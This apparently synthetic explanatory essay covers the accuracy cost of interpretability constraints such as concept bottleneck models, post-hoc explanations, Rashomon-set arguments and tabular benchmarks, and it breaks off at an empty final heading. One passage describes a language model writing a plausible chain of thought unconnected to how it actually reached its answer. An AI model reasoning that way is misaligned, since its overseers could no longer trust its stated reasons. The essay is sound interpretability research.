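# The capability cost of making AI systems reason through human concepts

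## What does it mean to force a model through human concepts?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, through a long chain of arithmetic. That arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by working through many examples. People can read the input and the output, but the numbers computed in between have no labels.

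Some researchers build systems whose predictions, reasoning or answers have to pass through concepts that people have named and can check. A person could then inspect the grounds for an output, correct a wrong step, and keep some oversight of work they would otherwise have to take on trust. But a system restricted to human concepts may perform worse than one free to use anything that works, and buyers may then prefer the one people can't inspect.

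### Why a network's numbers do not match human concepts

A classifier that names the species of bird in a photograph receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, with one set for the colour of each pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. The next layer does the same to the results, and so on through dozens of layers, until the last one gives a score for each species. The numbers partway through this process are the network's representation of the photograph.

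Training compares the final scores with the correct species, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs. It never checks whether the bird has a red wing. If some mixture of wing colour, twig texture and lighting happens to separate two species, training will keep it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, notes that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

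Some numbers in the representation each stand for a single property. But Barez and colleagues report that individual neurons, the units that produce those numbers, often respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network approximates a much larger one, in which each neuron would represent one concept, by using each of its neurons to represent several.

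In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) measured how well an ordinary bird classifier learns the attributes people use to describe birds when it isn't trained on them. They used a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for wing colour, beak shape and so on. They trained a network on species alone, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read each attribute off the network's internal numbers. The probe got about 9% of the attributes wrong, against 3% for networks trained directly on the attributes. The error rate makes the probe look better than it is, because most attributes are absent from any given bird and "no" is usually a safe guess. On the F1 score, which balances missed attributes against false alarms, the probe reached 0.77 and the attribute-trained networks 0.92. Much of the attribute information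 can therefore be roughly recovered from an ordinary network, but a probe can't show whether the network uses it to pick the species.

A further experiment by the same team shows that a network may rely on the background instead. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. Each species had one type of scene during training and a different one at test time. The ordinary network misnamed 63% of the test birds, while networks that had to go through the attributes misnamed about 48%. The scene had been an excellent predictor during training, and nothing in the training procedure indicated that the network shouldn't use it.

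*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines divide up the world differently, so that even a concept both seem to have, such as the sentiment of a sentence, will differ on close inspection. Its best-known example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and the general pattern behind it is still not understood. The paper does not test its premise, but if the premise holds, some of what is useful to a network may have no human name.

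### Three places to put the constraint

Designers can apply the constraint inside the model. They write a concept vocabulary, a fixed list of human-named properties such as "red wing", and insert a layer in which each number must correspond to one entry on the list. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts these concepts and then predicts the answer from them. Koh and colleagues tested this design on identifying bird species. A birder can look at the concept scores, see that the network has predicted a black wing, change it to red, and check whether the predicted species changes.

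The steps before that layer, from pixels to "black wing", are as opaque as in any other network. The label on a score also doesn't guarantee what the score contains. Saralajew, Pastor and Poeta (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that classifiers trained on people's attribute annotations for each photograph identify the right species only about 37% of the time, far below what concept models achieve on the same birds. The annotations are noisy, which makes the comparison less clear, but the gap is a reason to suspect that the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

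The constraint can also apply to written reasoning. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. A language model that accepts images might write that the bird is black with a red shoulder patch, weigh two candidate species and settle on the red-winged blackbird. Designers don't give the model a fixed list of concepts and only require that the intermediate work be in ordinary words. In the alternative, called latent reasoning, the model carries that work forward as internal numbers. Readers can follow a written argument, but they can't see the computation behind each word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, warn that a chain of thought may give a plausible reason unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. For example,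 the model could have identified the bird from the reeds behind it but written about the shoulder patch.

The loosest version of the constraint applies only to the final answer. The classifier may compute in any way, provided that its answer comes with a justification a birder can check: which field marks are visible, where they are in the picture, and why they rule out similar species. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an output legible if a person, or another trusted system, can understand it well enough to spot any error, and compares this to the written opinions that societies ask of courts. Legibility in this sense does not cover how the model reasoned internally. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model on school mathematics for correct answers only, people working under a time limit found its written solutions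 harder to judge. Training for checkable solutions gave up some of the accuracy, a loss they call a legibility tax.

Where to require human concepts depends on what could go wrong. If the danger is a false answer, a checkable justification may be enough, since a valid proof is valid however the model found it. A justification helps much less when the model reaches a right answer for a bad reason. A classifier that identifies birds by the scenery can list accurate field marks for every bird it gets right, and the fault will show only when the scenery changes. Catching the fault earlier requires some way to inspect the computation itself.

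### Explaining an ordinary model afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a decision, produced after the fact, for a model that was not built to be readable. A typical one for the bird classifier is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels the species score is most sensitive to. The model loses no capability because it is neither constrained nor changed, but the user can't be sure the explanation is true.

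Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this uncertainty is inherent. An explanation of this kind is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the reader cannot tell which. Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that the two models reach them in the same way. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and the explanation would then wrongly indicate that the original model uses race. Saliency maps have a different weakness. Rudin shows two nearly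 identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

Rudin's alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one whose actual computation is simple enough for a person to read. For example, three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that takes in more than 130 factors. A bird classifier with a concept layer meets this standard only in its last step, where it predicts species from attributes. Rudin treats readability as a spectrum, which seems right for partly readable models like this one.

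### Measuring the cost

The capability cost of a readability constraint is how much worse a system performs with the constraint than without it. There are two common ways to measure this.

The accuracy gap is the difference in task accuracy between the free and constrained models, in percentage points. If the free classifier names 82% of birds correctly and the constrained one 80%, the gap is two points. The compute-equivalent cost is how many times more computation the constrained model needs in training to match the free model's performance. If the free model needs compute C and the constrained model needs k × C, the cost is k. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections and a person can trace small pieces of the computation.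 They estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, both to train and to run, than ordinary models of comparable capability. This method constrains the network's structure and doesn't use a list of named properties, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of using human concepts.

The same constraint can look quite different depending on the measure. Early in training, a little more compute may recover a lost point of accuracy. Near the limit of what a model can reach on a task, the same point may take several times the compute. If the concept vocabulary leaves out information that the task requires, no amount of compute will close the gap, so the gap has no finite compute equivalent.

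Both measures also depend on what "the same system without it" means. Ideally the two systems share a backbone (the main body of the network, before any concept layer), the same training data and the same compute. The most accurate concept model that Koh and colleagues trained misnamed 19.9% of the test birds, and an ordinary network with the same backbone misnamed 17.5%, a gap of 2.4 points. But the ordinary network wasn't trained on the attribute labels. When the team trained an unconstrained network to predict those labels too, its error fell to 16.2%, which widens the gap to 3.7 points. The larger gap is the better estimate of how much accuracy the constraint loses, because both networks then learn from the same information. In the first comparison, only the concept model benefits from the labels, which offsets part of that loss.

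Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs compare language models in two ways. First, they train models with and without a layer of named concepts, using the same backbones, data and training schedule. Second, they compare their finished model, Steerling-8B, with other developers' models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times more training compute, and find that it comes within about 10% of those models' average benchmark performance. The second comparison helps show whether such a model is usable, but it is weak evidence of how much the concepts reduce capability, since the models also differ in data, design and compute. The first comparison is more controlled, but the concept layer adds weights of its own. The layer makes up about 89% of the whole model when the backbone has ten million weights and about 4% when it has eight billion, so a test on very small models partly measures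 the effect of the layer's size.

Rudin objects to many reported trade-offs on similar grounds, arguing that it is unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Rudin also objects that benchmarks hold the data fixed, whereas in practice people who can read a model often find and fix mistakes in the data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models and reprocessing the data brought significant gains, and the most accurate predictors were simple ones, so interpretability improved performance there. Rudin makes this case most confidently for data that already come as meaningful columns, such as age or number of past failures. The question is much more open for photographs and text, which do not come that way.

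### Which kind of alignment tax

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, use the broader term "alignment tax" for such costs. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) defines it as any additional cost of aligning a system, and separates performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at something), development taxes (researcher time, computing, payments for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay before release). Capability cost is a performance tax. Leike prefers to express it as the extra compute needed when the model is in use. For example, if a model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to make up for its lost performance, the tax is 100%. Compute-equivalent cost counts training compute instead, and a constraint could well raise one more than the other.

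Readable systems can also incur the other taxes. Someone had to label the birds' attributes, and Madsen and colleagues built an annotation system that attached concepts to more than a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. These development costs remain even when the accuracy gap is zero.

According to Leike, the performance tax people will accept depends on the competition. In a market where customers can easily switch, even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. AI systems that do alignment research don't have to beat a rival product, so a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable.

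## Why should a limited vocabulary cost accuracy?

A concept layer replaces a photograph with a list of properties, and any two photographs with the same list get the same answer. If they show different species, the model gets at least one of them wrong, no matter how well it was trained. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, describes exactly what is lost.

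### The information a vocabulary leaves out

Let X be the input (the photograph), Y the correct answer (the species), and C the list of concept values that the model computes from X. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. Its unit is the bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Then:

I(X;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y|C)

The term I(C;Y) is the information the concept values give about the species. The bar in I(X;Y|C) means "given", so this term is the information the photograph would add for someone who already knew the concept values. Together, the photograph and the concepts give the sum of these two terms. The identity holds because the model computes C from X, so the pair contains no more information than the photograph alone. A model that predicts from the concepts alone loses I(X;Y|C). In *In Defense of Information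 Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) treats a vocabulary as complete when this term is close to zero.

There is also a ceiling on accuracy:

best accuracy from concepts alone = Σ_c max_y P(c,y)

Here c is one pattern of concept values, such as "red wing, short beak", y is one possible answer, and P(c,y) is the share of all cases that have both that pattern and that answer. The model's best option for each pattern is to name the most common answer, which is correct for a share max_y P(c,y) of all cases. Σ_c adds these shares over all patterns.

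Suppose there are four equally likely species and two concepts:

| Species | Red wing | Long beak |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |
| D | no | no |

Suppose also that the photograph always determines the species, so that I(X;Y) is two bits. If "red wing" is the only concept, species A and B share a pattern. The model can name only one of them, and each makes up a quarter of all birds, so it gets at most a quarter of all birds right from this pattern. It gets at most another quarter right from the birds without red wings. Its accuracy is therefore at most 50%, and it loses one of the two bits. Adding "long beak" gives every species its own pattern, which raises the maximum accuracy to 100% and reduces the loss to zero.

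In practice, a network makes mistakes when detecting the beak. If the beak detector is right 90% of the time for every species and the wing detector is always right, the pattern "red wing, long beak" contains nine tenths of the birds of species A and one tenth of those of species B. Naming species A for this pattern is correct for 0.9 × 25% = 22.5% of all birds, so accuracy across the four patterns is 90%. If the wing detector is also right only 90% of the time, and the two detectors make errors independently, accuracy falls to 81%. Redundant concepts can offset such errors. With three independent 90% detectors for properties that always occur together, a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. Eight perfect yes-or-no attributes could distinguish 256 species, and the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used has 112 attributes for 200 species, which leaves plenty of room for redundancy.

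Lost information doesn't always reduce accuracy. Suppose a machine's records indicate a 10% risk of failure, and a detail missing from the vocabulary would move that to 5% or 15%. The best yes-or-no guess is "no failure" either way. The loss would show only in a measure that uses the probabilities themselves, such as how well the model ranks machines by risk. But when the input fully determines the answer, as in the bird example, any lost information lowers the highest possible accuracy, because some pattern must then cover more than one species.

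The ceiling applies to a model that passes on only the concept values. A model that passes on graded scores, such as 0.73 for "long beak", can exceed it because a score can encode more than its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training doesn't prevent this.

### Four sources of loss

Of the four causes, an incomplete vocabulary is the only one that the last term of the identity describes even when every concept is correct. More data and a better backbone can't remove it, because some species will still have identical concept patterns. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incompleteness is the norm, because concept labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. In one of his tests on the bird photographs, a model confined to 22 concepts named 47.6% of the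 birds correctly, while a model with an additional 500 unlabelled numbers reached 73.3%. Wrong concept predictions could explain only part of that difference, because even with all 22 concepts corrected by hand, the confined model was less accurate than the other model was after only several corrections. The remedies are to add concepts or to let information bypass them, though bypassing them gives up part of the constraint.

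More data and a better backbone reduce the loss from wrongly predicted concepts, like the missed beaks in the example, more directly than they reduce the other losses. But they can't help when the photograph doesn't show the concept, as when a leaf hides the beak. An unconstrained network can't detect the hidden beak either, but it can use cues outside the vocabulary, such as posture.

The final predictor may also be too simple to combine the concepts. Designers often make it a weighted sum so that people can read it. Suppose species A and D migrate, and B and C do not. The two concepts together determine whether a bird migrates, yet a weighted sum with a cut-off can classify at most three of the four species correctly. This is because a long beak indicates migration in red-winged birds and the opposite in the others, but the sum has to give it the same weight in both groups. Fixing this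 requires a different predictor, since more data or a better backbone doesn't help.

*BAM* (Koike, 2026) gives a real example, using an explainable boosting machine (EBM) to predict bicycle rentals. An EBM learns a curve for each column of a table, reads a score off each curve and adds up the scores. With single columns only, its typical error was 99.8 rentals. When it could also use scores that depend on pairs of columns, the error fell to 49.4. An hour that is busy on a working day may be quiet on a Sunday, and separate curves for hour and day can't represent that. But Koike argues that the learned pair functions are often so irregular that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike's own model uses just 15 components, each a single smooth hill or dip over two columns, and recovered much of the lost accuracy, with an error of 66.0.

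The remaining source is noisy concept labels, which arise when annotators make mistakes. If they mislabel one beak in ten at random, the correct label is still the most common one for any given kind of beak, and with enough photographs a detector can learn to ignore the errors. If they consistently call the beak of one species short when it is long, more photographs labelled the same way only teach the detector the same mistake. Someone has to correct the labels, because a better backbone would still learn the mistake, perhaps more precisely.

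### When the cost can be zero

For some tasks, the vocabulary is complete because people defined the answer in terms of its concepts. For example, whether a building meets a fire code depends on the properties that the code lists. A model confined to those properties loses no accuracy if it detects them correctly and combines them as the code does.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a more general argument based on how many good models a task allows. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set of a task contains all models whose error on the training data is below a chosen threshold. Breiman also believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin (2025),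 in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that if there are many good models, some are likely to be simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) formalize this argument in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. They treat every possible model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together, and assume that every complex model has a simpler one within some small distance δ. They then fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set. Each ball contains at least one simpler model, which is accurate because the ball lies inside the set, so there are at least as many simple, accurate models as balls. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that a larger Rashomon set contains more simple, accurate models.

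Rudin argues that noise should make the set of about equally accurate models large. Two people with identical records may have different outcomes, so the outcomes in any training set are partly due to chance. Complex models fit these chance patterns and do worse on new cases, which pushes analysts towards simpler families of models. Within those families, a larger share of models perform about equally well.

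The argument depends on what counts as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on a sheet of paper, such as a small decision tree optimised with modern computers or a generalized additive model (GAM), the family that EBMs belong to. Straight-line models are too simple. They can't fit a curve such as the risk of rearrest, which falls with age and then levels off. Simple models can also be slow to find, even when they have been proven to exist. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer to train.

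### Readable and opaque models on tables

The best evidence for Rudin's view comes from tabular data, which already come in named columns. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets. Across 68,500 runs, it found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

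*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reports a similarly small difference on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. The opaque models were gradient-boosted ensembles, which add up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Krishnamoorthy's readable method came within 1.4 points (0.014) of the ensembles' average AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Its models have roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts to inspect. EBMs did slightly better than this method but store much larger tables of scores. The performance lost therefore depends partly on how short the explanation has to be.

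These comparisons leave out the strongest current opaque models. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train in advance on a great many tables, and that then make predictions for a new table by taking its labelled rows as part of the input. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a benchmark of 51 datasets that covers them along with EBMs and tree ensembles. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with 1,000 points for a standard random forest (another tree ensemble). A lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of comparisons. The results in *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report from November, include these:

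| Method | Elo | Average distance from the best error |
|---|---|---|
| EBM (readable) | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM (opaque tree ensemble) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular (opaque foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average. By the Elo formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on about 98%. Elo counts wins but not their size, so the error column is a better guide to the lost accuracy. For an EBM with an AUC of 0.90, an error about a fifth lower would mean an AUC of 0.92. The EBM figures come from averaging several EBMs with different settings, which is harder to interpret than a single EBM. Without averaging, the tuned EBM's Elo rating is 1,220.

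How EBMs compare with XGBoost, another tree ensemble, depends a good deal on the datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that EBMs outrank XGBoost at predicting quantities in the PMLB collection. On TabArena's 13 datasets of that type, XGBoost is well ahead, with 1,444 points to 1,150. TabArena probably deserves more weight for practical purposes, because Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets by hand and rejected those that didn't represent a real prediction task. PMLB, as Billa and colleagues note, includes many synthetic datasets derived from exact equations.

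Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks had made no progress on a multitude of noisy problems, and could not. The newer results make that claim hard to defend for tables in general, though the 51 datasets they average over could still include noisy ones on which a readable model loses no accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) tries to make the foundation models themselves partly readable. It replaces the last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the known answers for past cases, and the resulting models matched existing foundation models on 55 datasets. Users can see which past cases counted and by how much, but an opaque network still determines which cases are similar.

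### Why the argument is weaker for images and text

Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so its label is hardly random. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate in vision and language. This is consistent with the accuracy ceiling, because when the input determines the answer, any information that the concepts lose reduces accuracy.

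Noise can't be the whole explanation, however. Developers train language models to predict the next word, which is a noisy problem because many different words can follow the same sentence. Yet large networks are far better at it than simple models. The assumption that every complex model has a simple one close by seems to fail here.

The form of the data helps explain why. Unlike a named column in a table, the brightness of one pixel indicates almost nothing by itself. A beak appears only in the arrangement of hundreds of pixels. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse when the answer depends mainly on combinations of many features, and that decision trees are limited because each split uses a single feature. Short rules are therefore useless when written in terms of pixels, and writing them in terms of beaks requires a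 large network to detect the beaks first.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and several colleagues made the stronger claim that some interpretable networks for images are as accurate as their unconstrained versions. One type compares a new image with past cases. This constrains how the network reasons but doesn't limit it to a list of properties that people wrote in advance, so its accuracy is only weak evidence that a network limited to such a list would be as accurate as an unconstrained one.

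## How far do concept bottleneck models fall short of unconstrained networks?

Concept bottleneck models offer a more direct test for images, because their answers can depend only on properties that someone chose in advance. Researchers have built them for tasks ranging from grading knee X-rays to recognising a thousand kinds of object, usually with an unconstrained network on the same backbone for comparison. The concept models were slightly more accurate than the unconstrained network on the knee X-rays, but on one set of everyday photographs a concept model was 18 points less accurate.

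### How the model works

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept encoder g turns the input x into one score per concept, ĉ = g(x). A label predictor f then predicts the answer from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to have one number per concept, and train it with a penalty for differences between each number and the label for its concept. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as an answer, though the trained model needs only the input.

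Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the predictor learns from the human concept labels and doesn't see the encoder's scores until the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the predictor then learns from the encoder's actual scores, so it can adapt to the encoder's usual mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise:

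error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes concept errors. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary network. A very large λ approximates sequential training. At intermediate values, the encoder can shift a concept score away from its label if that improves the answer.

Correcting a concept, as when the birder changes a black wing to a red one, is called an intervention. The person overwrites the concept's score, and the predictor recomputes the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's true labels.

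### Birds and knees

On the bird photographs, concept models came within 2.4 points of the ordinary network's error only when trained jointly. The joint model used a λ, the weight on the concept loss, of only 0.01. Independent and sequential training, in which the species labels can't influence the concept scores, gave errors of 24.0% and 24.3%, more than 6 points worse than the ordinary network.

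The knee task used 36,369 data points from a study of osteoarthritis. The bottleneck model predicted severity on a four-level scale from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The ordinary network's typical error was 0.441 grades, while sequential and joint training of the bottleneck model both achieved 0.418. An unconstrained network that also learned from the concept labels reached 0.425, so most of the improvement probably came from the extra labels, but the constraint did not measurably increase the error. Radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, so the set is nearly complete by definition.

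The sequential knee model also needed less data, performing about as well with roughly a quarter of the X-rays as the ordinary network did with all of them. But each X-ray came with ten concept labels as well as its grade, so the model reduced the number of X-rays needed more than the amount of annotation. On the bird task, the joint model had only a slight advantage when data were scarce.

Koh and colleagues give a simplified analysis of when a bottleneck should help. They assume that the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise, and that the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. With a large amount of training data:

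excess error of independent concept model / excess error of ordinary model ≤ ((k/d)σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C)

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and ten times as much noise in the answer as in the concepts, a concept bottleneck model's excess error (the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable) is at most a tenth of an unconstrained model's. A few cleanly labelled concepts can therefore make learning much easier, but this bound assumes that they contain everything the answer depends on.

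Interventions worked well on the knee task, where correcting just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, they improved the independent and sequential models but not the joint model, which had come closest to the ordinary network's accuracy. A second joint model, whose predictor received probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded scores, did improve with corrections, but its error was 22.4%, 4.9 points worse than the ordinary network's.

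### Doing without hand labels

Few datasets have concept labels for every example. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid the need for such labels by adding concepts to a trained network. For a concept such as "stripes", they collect 50 pairs of images, one with stripes and one without, which can come from another dataset. They find the boundary that best separates the two groups in the network's representation. The direction perpendicular to this boundary represents "stripes", and an image's score for the concept is how far its representation extends in that direction. They keep the network frozen and train only a sparse linear predictor for the task, which is a weighted sum of the concept scores with few non-zero weights.

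They can also get the directions from CLIP, a model trained to place images and matching text close together, by giving it a word such as "stripes". On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 everyday classes, this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.0%, compared with 70.1% for the unconstrained model.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) automate the vocabulary too. They ask the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They delete phrases that are too long, too similar to a class name or to one another, or absent from the training images. CLIP then scores how well each image matches each remaining phrase, and the concept layer learns to reproduce the pattern of those scores from the backbone's representation. They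 drop any concept the layer can't reproduce well enough. The final predictor uses only 25 to 35 concepts per class. Theirs was the first concept bottleneck model to scale to ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) also uses GPT-3 and CLIP, but keeps up to 50 short descriptions per class. Its selection method favours descriptions that CLIP associates with few classes and that cover different aspects of a class. Averaged over 11 datasets, its model, LaBo, reached 85.7% accuracy, against 87.4% for a linear probe, a single layer of weights trained directly on the frozen backbone's output. With one training image per class, LaBo led by 63.4% to 51.7%. GPT-3's descriptions supply knowledge that the probe has to learn from examples. By four images per class, the two were about level.

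The table compares these models with their unconstrained counterparts. It includes two further tests of the label-free method, using other backbones, from *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024). CUB is the bird collection, CIFAR-10 has ten everyday classes, and Places365 has 365 types of scene. The gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

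| Task | Concept model | Backbone and baseline | Without concepts | With concepts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Joint, Koh and colleagues | Inception-v3, trained on the task | 82.5% | 80.1% | 2.4 |
| CUB | Post-hoc, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | ResNet-18, public bird classifier | 61.2% | 58.8% | 2.4 |
| CUB | Label-free, Oikarinen and colleagues | ResNet-18, public bird classifier | 76.7% | 74.3% | 2.4 |
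| CUB | LaBo, Yang and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32, linear probe | 75.5% | 71.8% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Post-hoc, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50, linear probe | 88.8% | 77.7% | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-free, Oikarinen and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50, linear probe | 88.8% | 86.4% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Post-hoc, Yuksekgonul and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50, linear probe | 70.1% | 52.0% | 18.1 |
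| CIFAR-100 | Label-free, Oikarinen and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50, linear probe | 70.1% | 65.1% | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LaBo, Yang and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50, linear probe | 70.1% | 69.1% | 1.0 |
| Places365 | Label-free, Oikarinen and colleagues | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 48.6% | 43.7% | 4.9 |
| Places365 | Label-free, Schrodi and colleagues | ResNet-18 trained on Places365 | 53.7% | 50.7% | 3.0 |
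| ImageNet | Label-free, Oikarinen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| ImageNet | Label-free, Schrodi and colleagues | ResNet-50 V2 | 80.9% | 78.1% | 2.8 |

Apart from the post-hoc models on the two CIFAR collections, every gap is 5 points or less. But the automated vocabularies include some concepts that no photograph shows. One of LaBo's top three concepts for the Barberton daisy is that it is named after a city, and one for the Arctic tern lists the countries where it breeds. When Yang and colleagues showed people the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a concept, people agreed on average that the concept applied to only 14% of them.

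*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested the quality of such concepts more systematically. The methods it compared used the same expert list of concepts but got their labels from different sources. The quality of the automatic labels depended heavily on the model that produced them and on the type of image. On the birds, the object detector Grounding DINO achieved 97% precision (the share of its positive labels that are right) and 90% recall (the share of true cases it finds), while CLIP achieved 53% and 58%. On computer-drawn shapes, CLIP's figures were only about 30%.

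A small accuracy gap is not evidence that a model's concepts are right, because poor concepts often had little effect on the final answers. On the birds, the label-free model's F1 score for species was 0.68, almost equal to the 0.69 of a model trained on expert labels, but its average AUC for the concepts was 0.25, against 0.91 for the other model. Random guessing should give an AUC of about 0.5, so 0.25 is odd, but the difference between the models is very large. When predicting gender from photographs of celebrities, the label-free model gave better answers than the expert-labelled one (0.99 against 0.95), although it predicted the concepts less well (0.41 against 0.75).

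### Concept embeddings and side channels

Another way to reduce the gap is to let each concept carry more than one number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors (lists of numbers) for each concept i: c⁺ᵢ for when the concept is present and c⁻ᵢ for when it is absent. The model also estimates the probability pᵢ that the concept is present, and passes on a mixture:

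ĉᵢ = pᵢc⁺ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)c⁻ᵢ

A person corrects the concept by setting pᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the method sets a random quarter of the probabilities to their true values, so that the predictor learns to respond to corrections.

The team tested this on celebrity photographs with a deliberately incomplete set of concepts. Eight yes-or-no attributes defined 256 classes, but the model received only six of the attributes as concepts, so even perfect knowledge of those six left four possible classes. The embedding model was still about 5 points more accurate than an unconstrained network of the same capacity, and it also responded well to corrections.

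This is probably because the vectors carry information about the two missing attributes. Each vector had 16 numbers in this test, while the user sees only one probability per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the model still predicts entirely through the concepts, because the concept labels help train each whole vector. But Saralajew and colleagues found that the visible scores aren't enough to reconstruct such a model's answers on the bird task.

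A side channel adds a separate path from the input to the answer. In their hybrid version, Yuksekgonul and colleagues train the concept model, freeze it, and then train a second predictor directly on the backbone's representation to correct the remaining errors. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the unconstrained network's 70.1%. They report that the second predictor mainly fixes mistakes and leaves confident predictions alone, but accept that it may dominate when the concepts are inadequate.

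Side channels also make corrections less reliable. If someone changes "black wing" to "red wing", the side channel may still carry evidence of a black wing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested models with extra unlabelled numbers beside the concept scores and found that interventions had little effect on the models' accuracy. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) propose penalising a model during training for relying on its side channel. This gives designers some control over the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

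### Learning from an opaque teacher

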